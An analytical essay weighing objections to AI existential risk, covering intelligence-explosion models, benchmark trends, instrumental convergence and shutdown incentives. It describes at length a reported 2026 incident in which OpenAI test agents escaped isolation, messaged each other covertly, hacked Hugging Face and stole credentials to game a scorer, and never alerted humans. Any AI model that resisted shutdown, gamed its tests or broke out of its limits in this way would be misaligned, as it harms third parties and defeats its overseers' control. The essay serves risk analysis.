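Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is how much of it each further unit of intelligence requires. If a machine's design effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which could still be quite slow. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The model breaks down at that point, because nothing real becomes infinite.

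### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticizes this reasoning in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and needs much more support than a demonstration that it is possible. Fast growth often stops. A famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

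Thorstad's main reason for expecting AI to slow down is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it produced less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help much, because even better researchers would be left with the harder problems.

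But progress doesn't always slow when new ideas get harder to find. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity in the field fell eighteenfold, because companies kept adding people and money. AI that can do research would also add researchers. Progress would then depend on whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad's examples show only that they do get harder to find.

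He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times faster overnight, and the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across. This is a good argument against unlimited growth but a weaker one against the premise that AI will become dangerous, since research at ten times the present speed would fit a decade of progress into a year.

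Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence does not necessarily grow as fast as computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reserve modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He asks his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially.

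This objection depends a lot on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in the odds of winning, and it is unclear which of the two measures the growth in intelligence.

Thorstad's objections to Chalmers and Bostrom are stronger. Chalmers's example of Turing is a single case from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, and plenty of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Bostrom based falling recalcitrance on Moore's law and assumed that the effort behind it was roughly constant, but that effort rose enormously. Thorstad also says it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, which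 is a stronger claim than his arguments support. They show that two well-known defences fail and that the burden of proof is heavy, but they don't settle what measurements of AI research might show.

### Powerful methods with slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts do not depend on how intelligent AI becomes. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society, but they expect the change to be gradual and under human direction, as it was with those technologies.

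"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between the invention of a method, the making of products that use it, and the spread of those products through society. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. People first use the editor to build simple apps, and only later change how they work to suit it. Factories adopted electric motors in a similar way. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines.

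Narayanan and Kapoor expect the adoption of AI to lag by decades in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations and regulators change slowly. They also distrust benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A model can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. Benchmark scores measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to economic effects.

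This view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such readers might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, quick adoption in hospitals, courts and factories would refute their view, but an impressive new model would not. So far there is little sign of large effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

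A critic writes in *AI is not normal technology* that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that's so, it doesn't make the essay false. A better objection is that slow adoption by everyone else may not protect anyone, because AI developers themselves adopt AI very quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. AI could speed up AI research in this way even if no one else adopted it. The AI systems that hacked into real companies in the summer of 2026 also didn't need those companies to adopt them.

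Slow change in the physical world is a more serious limit. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that AI depends on people to run mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping. They expect robotics to advance more slowly than software, which can be copied almost instantly and improved automatically. An AI that excels at research but relies on human electricians is less powerful than its test scores suggest, though it might still persuade or pay them to help.

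### The missing-ingredient objection

Other critics think the method itself is wrong. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) summarizes this view. It cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wrote with Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if trained until the heat death of the universe. LeCun and Browning want AI to learn directly from the world. Marcus thinks developers will have to return to symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules and concepts. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

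Brookings also said in July 2025 that gains from larger training runs had stalled and that language models were no longer improving exponentially, as they had in 2022 and 2023. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician.

Neither claim fairly describes late 2026. The software tasks that models can complete grew several times longer in the year around the article's publication, and agents now write most of Anthropic's code and run experiments there. Even if larger training runs did bring smaller returns, developers found other ways to improve their models.

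That doesn't refute LeCun or Marcus. Today's leading systems also learn from images, from practice with computer tools and from trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so their progress doesn't test what language alone could do. The 76% may also have been right that scaling wasn't enough. But if developers can add whatever is missing as they go, the objection is little help in estimating how soon AI could become powerful enough. Some of the gaps listed in the surveyed researchers' report do seem to remain. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may stay weak at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings.

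Brookings also includes the philosopher Shannon Vallor's argument that general intelligence requires sentience and that language models have nothing that could feel pain or desire. Even if she is right about general intelligence, this has little bearing on how dangerous AI could be. A chess program can win without feeling anything, and a system could be very good at writing malicious software or planning a campaign in the same way.

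### What the tests show, and where they run out

The most quoted measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 managed tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about twelve hours two years later. According to Anthropic, this length now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven.

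Anthropic says models can "reliably" complete these tasks, but they fail at half of them, which would not seem reliable in an employee. The tasks also have clear goals and results that are easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR can measure without writing new tasks. So although the chart can show that models have improved a lot, it can't show how much further the newest ones have gone.

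Still, this is close to the measure Thorstad asked for. A doubling every four months is an eightfold increase each year, whereas the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Thorstad could reply that the length of a task isn't the same as intelligence. He could also point to the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying computing power by a given factor adds about the same number of points to that score each time, which is the pattern he described. Both measures cover much the same models, so tests can't settle whether intelligence is growing exponentially until people agree on what to measure.

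AI models are also nearing the top scores on benchmarks used to measure their abilities. In SWE-bench, a model has to repair software based on a real bug report, and scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. In CORE-Bench, it has to reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data, and scores rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. Some of this improvement may come from memory, since SWE-bench uses public code whose repairs a model could have seen in training. A nearly perfect score also doesn't show whether a system is just good enough to reach it or far better.

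### What the developers report about their own research

Anthropic has published a good deal about how it uses Claude to build Claude, much of it from inside the company, where outsiders can't check it. It does attach caveats to most of the figures:

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Why to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines, not value; Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain |
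| Output that 130 research staff thought they gained from Mythos Preview | Median of about 4 times | People estimated their own productivity; Anthropic expects the true gain was lower |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3 times faster in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | People fixed the goal and the scoring in advance |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher | 51% of cases in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had gone off course, and another Claude judged |

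The result on training code is striking because a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But computers have always done well at this sort of work, where the target is fixed and the program can try something, time it and try again.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom, letting them devise and run their own tests of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

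Anthropic thinks people still have a large advantage over AI in choosing what to work on. It argues that this may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while great ideas come years apart. That may be true of the past few years, but if experiments became easy to run in large numbers, knowing which ones are worth running would become more valuable.

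OpenAI's figures show how much its researchers use AI, but not how much they gain from it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes a chart of the company's daily spending on coding agents for its median researcher. The amount rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The company probably wouldn't spend that much on a useless tool, but some of the rise may come from more expensive models.

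Despite this activity, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is compatible with employees feeling four times as productive, because AI can speed up some of the work and not the rest. If AI makes half of the necessary work four times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original time, so progress is only 1.6 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that the people who review it have become the bottleneck.

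### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, have turned Good's argument into something that people can measure. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. In their basic model, that happens when:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing they need to reach a given ability. Ȧ is the rate at which researchers improve that efficiency, and C is the capability of the resulting AI. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. ε(Ȧ, A) measures how past progress affects new progress, and it is well below 1 in most industries because ideas get harder to find. The product describes the new loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI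 finds better algorithms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that past progress contributes 0.4 and the loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is 0.8, and growth slows even though AI is helping to improve itself. If AI becomes twice as useful to research, the loop contributes 0.8, the total is 1.2, and progress accelerates. Good missed that progress could either slow or accelerate when a machine designs better machines.

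To estimate which side we are on, they rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The Epoch index rises by about 6.5 points when computing power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so the loop sustains itself if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

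To estimate the actual gain per point, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The result is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points. The 9% estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overrate their own gains and labour is only one of the things that research needs.

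On this estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is less secure than it looks. The gain per point is an average, so it would not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would rise to about 40% at the low end and fall to about 7% at the high end. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and say that the return on extra capability seems to be increasing. In a METR (2026) note, two of them add that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

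Rapid progress doesn't show that the threshold is near, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to compare the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In that model, more productive research speeds up progress but doesn't necessarily make it self-amplifying. A company can get better results every month only because it spends more every month, in which case progress slows when the money runs out.

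Even if an acceleration did begin, it might be brief. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models the common complaint that AI only gets the low-hanging fruit by comparing a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Some improvements are also limited. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Experiments need computing power, which needs electricity and buildings, and developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

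Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will advance. In August 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power (hardware and better algorithms together) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He has a closer view of the work than most people, but also more incentive to believe it will succeed. His forecast isn't directly comparable with the others, because a system could build its successor without speeding up progress.

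### Which objections survive

The events of 2026 have most weakened the claims that progress had stopped and that AI agents had nothing to offer AI research. At least some of what agents now do at Anthropic is research by any reasonable definition. Thorstad's case has held up better, but it has changed. He argued from drugs, crops and computer chips that self-improvement would run into diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues include diminishing returns in their model and still get a result not far from the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Such an explosion now looks less like a fantasy and more like an open empirical question, though the current estimate supports Thorstad.

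The objection that has held up best is that AI may improve quickly at some things and slowly at the rest. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. AI could keep improving its own algorithms even if only the narrow capabilities advanced. Nearly all the impressive results come from software and other work that a computer can score, so they are consistent with an AI becoming superhuman at programming while remaining mediocre at running a business. Overcoming humanity would presumably also take skill in politics, deception and logistics, and nobody has an equivalent of METR's chart for those skills. Gains in narrow capabilities could spill over into broad ones, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn much faster from experience, but that hasn't happened yet.

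AI could also become powerful enough without an intelligence explosion. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's twelve hours, it would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in roughly two and a half years. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would take a little over four years. The trend could slow well before then, as population growth did.

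Thorstad approves of attempts like Carlsmith's to argue for the danger without assuming an intelligence explosion, but he thinks these arguments require more explanation. If AI improves gradually, rival systems have time to catch up and people have time to learn from smaller failures, so it is harder to see how one system would come to dominate. If it has no godlike powers, someone has to explain how ordinary ones like hacking, money and influence would be enough for it to dominate. A machine that could do a year's programming unaided would be extremely useful and probably dangerous, but it would face billions of people, many of them with similar machines.

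## Whether powerful AI would escape human control

The second premise is that people will one day be unable to correct a very capable AI or shut it down. If they always could, it would be no great danger. Those who believe this premise expect the danger to arise because almost any goal is easier to reach with more time, more resources and nobody in the way. They don't usually expect an AI to hate people or want freedom.

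### Why an AI might resist correction

Torben Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers in Belgium, reconstruct the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In outline:

1. People can't specify exactly what they want.
2. Whatever a system's final goal, certain other goals will help it get there: staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming cleverer and keeping its final goal from changing.
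3. AI may improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people.
4. Once the system is in use, people find that it isn't doing what they meant. They try to change its goal or shut it down, and it has a reason to resist.
5. A system far more intelligent than people would foresee their attempts and defeat them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the first step with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too. Bostrom called the second step instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one pursued only because it serves another goal, as most people pursue money. The least obvious instrumental goal is keeping the final goal unchanged. Suppose a system's goal is to make as much steel as possible, and its owners plan to retrain it to care about air pollution too. The retrained system would make less steel, so the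 retraining threatens the system's current goal. NDTV Profit (2026) reports a similar recent warning from Hinton that an AI could arrive at subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even if nobody intended any harm.

An AI system could have a reason to resist shutdown even if it had no fear of death. Suppose a system scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a chance p that people will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 1 − p. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 1 − c, where c is whatever it expects to lose by doing so, for example because people may notice and stop it for good. It does better by disabling the switch whenever c is smaller than p, as when the chance of a shutdown is 5% and the expected loss from resisting is 1%.

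People might stay safe by making c large. They can do this by watching the system closely, or by training it to give so much weight to human instructions that it loses more by overriding them than it gains from the task. The worry is that watching gets harder as systems become more capable, because they get better at avoiding notice, and that nobody knows how to make sure the training works.

The argument is about what would be useful to a system that consistently pursues a fixed goal. It isn't obvious that trained models do this, and many goals, such as booking a restaurant table for tonight, give a system little reason to seize power. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to expect some tendency to seek power, but it doesn't establish how strong that tendency is. There was hardly any evidence to check this against when Bostrom published his book in 2014, but by August 2026 there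 was a detailed record of one large failure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had set up the AI agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was the most serious of the break-outs Marks had in mind.

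OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

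The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents soon found ways to get the right answers without doing the work, but they had concluded from a published paper that the automatic scorer would also check their methods. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

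The investigators looked closely at 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping their fellow agents. An agent could have several motives, but the main one was learning about the scorer for roughly 60 agents and finding solutions or records for roughly 30. An AI system sorted the agents by motive, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

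The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the answers they already had would have passed, and attacking another company for several days gained them nothing on the test.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is fair about motive, but the attack wasn't an innocent misunderstanding. In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, the models often noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. One justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it". Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would be manipulating a person. But of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least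 four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the inquiry covered, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had only six days on its premises. They read about 1,300 very long transcripts, largely with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They weren't confident that they would have noticed if the model had lied to them (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026).

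This behavior partly fits Bostrom's theory. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials in case these were useful to the group, which is very close to what he described. The evidence fits his prediction of self-preservation less well. Several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own run, because the result would help the others, and one of them reasoned that sacrifice was "rational" since its own prospects were close to nil.

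Those sacrifices are compatible with the theory, which treats staying on only as a means to an end. An agent with a hopeless task has little reason to stay on. A simpler possible explanation is that these agents had just learned to help other agents. OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams, and it suspects that the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of that training. Either way, the events in July are much better evidence that AI agents will gather resources nobody offered them than that they will fight to stay switched on.

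### A tool with an off-switch

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks that talk of rogue AI misdescribes AI. At a summit in New Delhi, he said that no one blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it. NDTV Profit reports that he wants to hold the people who run AI responsible, and that he warned that some businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it".

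Ng is right that OpenAI is to blame, because it set up the tests, even though the agents did the hacking. But people can be fully responsible for something they don't control, as the owner of a dangerous dog is. OpenAI didn't control its agents the way a person controls a hammer, because it chose the task but the agents decided to hack Hugging Face. A system that only answered questions would be more like a hammer, but companies pay for agents because agents decide for themselves which steps to take to complete a task.

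The other half of the objection is that even a badly behaved machine has a plug. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, was asked about AI causing human extinction, and wondered whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. (He has since come to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of what people might do with it.)

In July, people did notice what was happening and stop it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which worked completely. The agents responded rather meekly. One concluded that the service was probably overloaded and planned to wait for it to recover. OpenAI was slower. The agents were still working inside its network on 19 July, when an alert led staff to investigate and start stopping the tests. OpenAI had a working off-switch the whole time, but for more than a week after the attack began, it didn't understand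 that it needed to use it.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be much harder to switch off. It could store copies of itself in many places, threaten people who tried to switch it off, or become so much a part of power grids and financial networks that turning it off would cause widespread disruption. The last possibility seems the most troubling because it doesn't require a superintelligence or even a plan. A bank that handed its payments to an AI system and dismissed the staff who used to run them would hesitate to switch the system off, however strangely it behaved. Copying is harder than it sounds, at least for now, because the largest models need racks of specialised chips that somebody owns and pays for. An AI that could break into data centres might get round that, but it would have to keep doing so without anyone questioning the extra cost.

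### Too clever to be so stupid

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a better-known version of Andreessen's charge that the story contradicts itself. In *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that it requires people to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He says it also requires the machine to be brilliant enough to outwit everyone, yet so dim that it causes a catastrophe by misunderstanding a simple request.

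Organisations can be skilled at building something and careless in handling it, as many industrial accidents have shown, so the contradiction about people is not a real one. The contradiction about the machine is more interesting because it depends on what intelligence is.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon gave this version of the objection its scholarly form in a 2022 paper, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They distinguish two senses of the word:

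- *Instrumental intelligence* is skill at finding the means to a given goal. A system can have a great deal of it and never ask whether the goal is any good.
- *General intelligence* is the kind people have. It includes the ability to think about goals, to ask which are worth pursuing and to give some of them up.

Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for extinction relies on two senses of "intelligence". One premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, which they think is plausible only for general intelligence. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they think is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and at least one premise is false if it keeps the same meaning.

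This argument shows that "superintelligence" often implies more than its users have defined. But people could lose control of a system that was intelligent only in the instrumental sense. It would need to be better than they are at planning, breaking into computers and persuading people, which are all instrumental skills. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Their case would be stronger if they could show that a system unable to question its goals must also be a poor strategist. A general who can't question any of his orders will probably lose, but most of what he needs to question is intermediate, such as whether to hold a particular hill, and he can reconsider that through instrumental reasoning. It isn't clear that he also needs to question the goal of winning the war.

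Even if a system could reflect on its final goal, it would need a standard to judge that goal by, and if the standard is the goal it already has, the goal will pass. People know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it leads to children, and they use contraception anyway. Similarly, a machine might understand what its makers intended and not care. But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. She could be right if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would recognise and act on, but philosophers have argued about that since Plato without settling it.

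The agents in July combined the two qualities that Pinker and Andreessen think can't go together. They were skilful enough to break into a well-defended company, and foolish enough to do it to get past a check that didn't exist. This doesn't refute the objection, because a much more capable system might not make that mistake. But avoiding the mistake wouldn't have brought the agents under control. If they had understood the scorer perfectly, they would have cheated on the first day and got away with it. They also understood that nobody had authorised the attack, and they carried it out anyway. More intelligence alone wouldn't necessarily make agents act on that understanding.

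### Whether the fault lies with people

Some critics accept that AI could do enormous harm but think the danger comes from human weakness, such as carelessness, greed or a readiness to believe the hype. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning like this:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
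3. So people can reduce the risk in that way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If people can reduce the risk by doing something worthwhile anyway, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The argument concludes that there is little need to study extreme scenarios. Critics say it contains an important truth but doesn't justify that conclusion. They object that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which frailties matter. They also question the first premise, that a disaster would require human frailty. Several groups of researchers might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them, because nobody put their results together. A defender can reply that failing to put the results together is itself a frailty. But if every possible disaster counts as human frailty, the premise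 is true by definition and doesn't help prevent any of them.

The July attack supports this verdict. OpenAI admits that it ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for its public products, and that one of its teams had seen signs of trouble in late May that didn't reach the people who later needed to know. It also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. A critic could fairly say that people made all of these mistakes, but nobody could have listed them in advance as examples of carelessness. Identifying them took weeks of research into what the agents did and why, which is the kind of research that would be unnecessary if the argument's conclusion were right.

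Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing when they add that humanity probably gets only one chance with a superintelligence. Anyone who makes the argument from frailty would presumably deny this, so the claim needs separate support before it can count against them. Their point about expert disagreement is stronger. Hinton and LeCun, two of the most respected researchers in the field, disagree completely about the danger, so at least one of them is badly wrong. If people that knowledgeable can be so wrong, then human frailty includes an inability to tell how dangerous a system is, which nobody has a programme to correct.

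### How many chances there will be to stop

The most reassuring objection is that a catastrophe can't happen all at once. Richards and colleagues list several points at which people could step in. AI depends on people for everything from electricity to chips, so it couldn't do without us until it controlled a fully automated economy, and we could reconsider at each step towards one. Until then, they suggest, a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. They add that AI couldn't use weapons of mass destruction unless somebody had connected it to them.

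Swoboda and colleagues put the argument in this form:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, the world would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the surrender of control over the resources it needs, the full automation of the economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people can step in to prevent or reduce the danger.

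Pinker and others conclude that people can prevent an AI catastrophe if they make the right decisions. His advice to anyone who can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer is "don't build one".

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly useless, because it could make money on the financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into weapons it had not been given. They see more hope in the decision about whether to build it, but that would require people to recognise a system as dangerous before finishing it, and then all agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen. New abilities often appear in models without warning, and no laboratory joined when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023.

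Their case against the later checkpoints is weaker than it looks, because it assumes a system that is by definition better than people at getting round obstacles. That doesn't show that anyone will build such a system, or that the world will jump to it directly from the present ones. Many systems in between could be dangerous but beatable, and the later checkpoints might work well against those. In July, Hugging Face stopped the agents at a checkpoint of this kind by withdrawing their access.

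A better objection to Richards and colleagues' argument about dependence is that an AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to let them decide anything. Farmers depend on their cattle and still control them. So the argument, if it works, counts against the claim that an AI would kill everyone, but not against the claim that people would lose control.

The July attack strongly supports Swoboda and colleagues on recognition. OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that on 27 June a security tool flagged the agents' activity, and that the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July the security team repaired an outage the agents had caused and let the tests resume.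 The repairs happened to delete the agents' messages, but three days later the agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI has since said that some of these signs should have led it to act earlier.

The third premise was true on each of those occasions, since people could have stepped in. But the conclusion is only that people can prevent a catastrophe, and safety depends on whether they will. How much safety several checkpoints add depends on whether they fail independently. If each of five checkpoints had a 70% chance of stopping a dangerous system, and they failed independently, all five would fail only about once in 400 times. But if they tend to fail for the same reason, such as a rush to finish before a competitor or a shared belief that the system is harmless, the chance that all of them fail could be close to the 30% chance that one does. The failures at OpenAI did have something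 in common, since the people who handled the later signs didn't know what those who saw the first ones had found.

OpenAI suspended some of its training after the attack, so it is no longer true that frontier developers never stop for safety reasons. But it made that decision on its own and after an accident, which is much easier than getting every competitor to hold back before anything has gone wrong.

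### Engineering faults or a warning

Ng was not alarmed by the same attack. According to NDTV Profit, he said these were "engineering problems to be solved" and gave OpenAI credit for now taking the security of its agents more seriously. He said that nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, but that engineers kept finding and fixing faults until they could control aeroplanes pretty well, and that AI is in the middle of the same process.

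Much of what OpenAI found supports him, because it points to ordinary fixes. When OpenAI ran its models with the instructions and software that its customers get, their tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It also calculated that the monitoring it now uses, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The monitoring result may partly reflect hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with this attack in mind. And even if a hundredfold reduction had cut the 700 attackers to seven, the attack might still have succeeded, because it took only one agent to find a way in and tell the others.

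Like Ng's reading, the alarming one doesn't depend on malice. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they seem to have had nothing against it. They were very persistent, they had an impossible task, and the people in charge didn't see what was happening. Pessimists had always said that control would be lost in roughly this way, though on a far larger scale. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went much further. She wrote, Mother Jones reports, that compared with the incidents of six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that she wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late. She had seen more of the evidence than almost anyone, but this was still a feeling, and nobody can measure how close AI is to a takeover. The agents never had a plan to take over anything, and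 a company with far fewer resources than a government shut them out.

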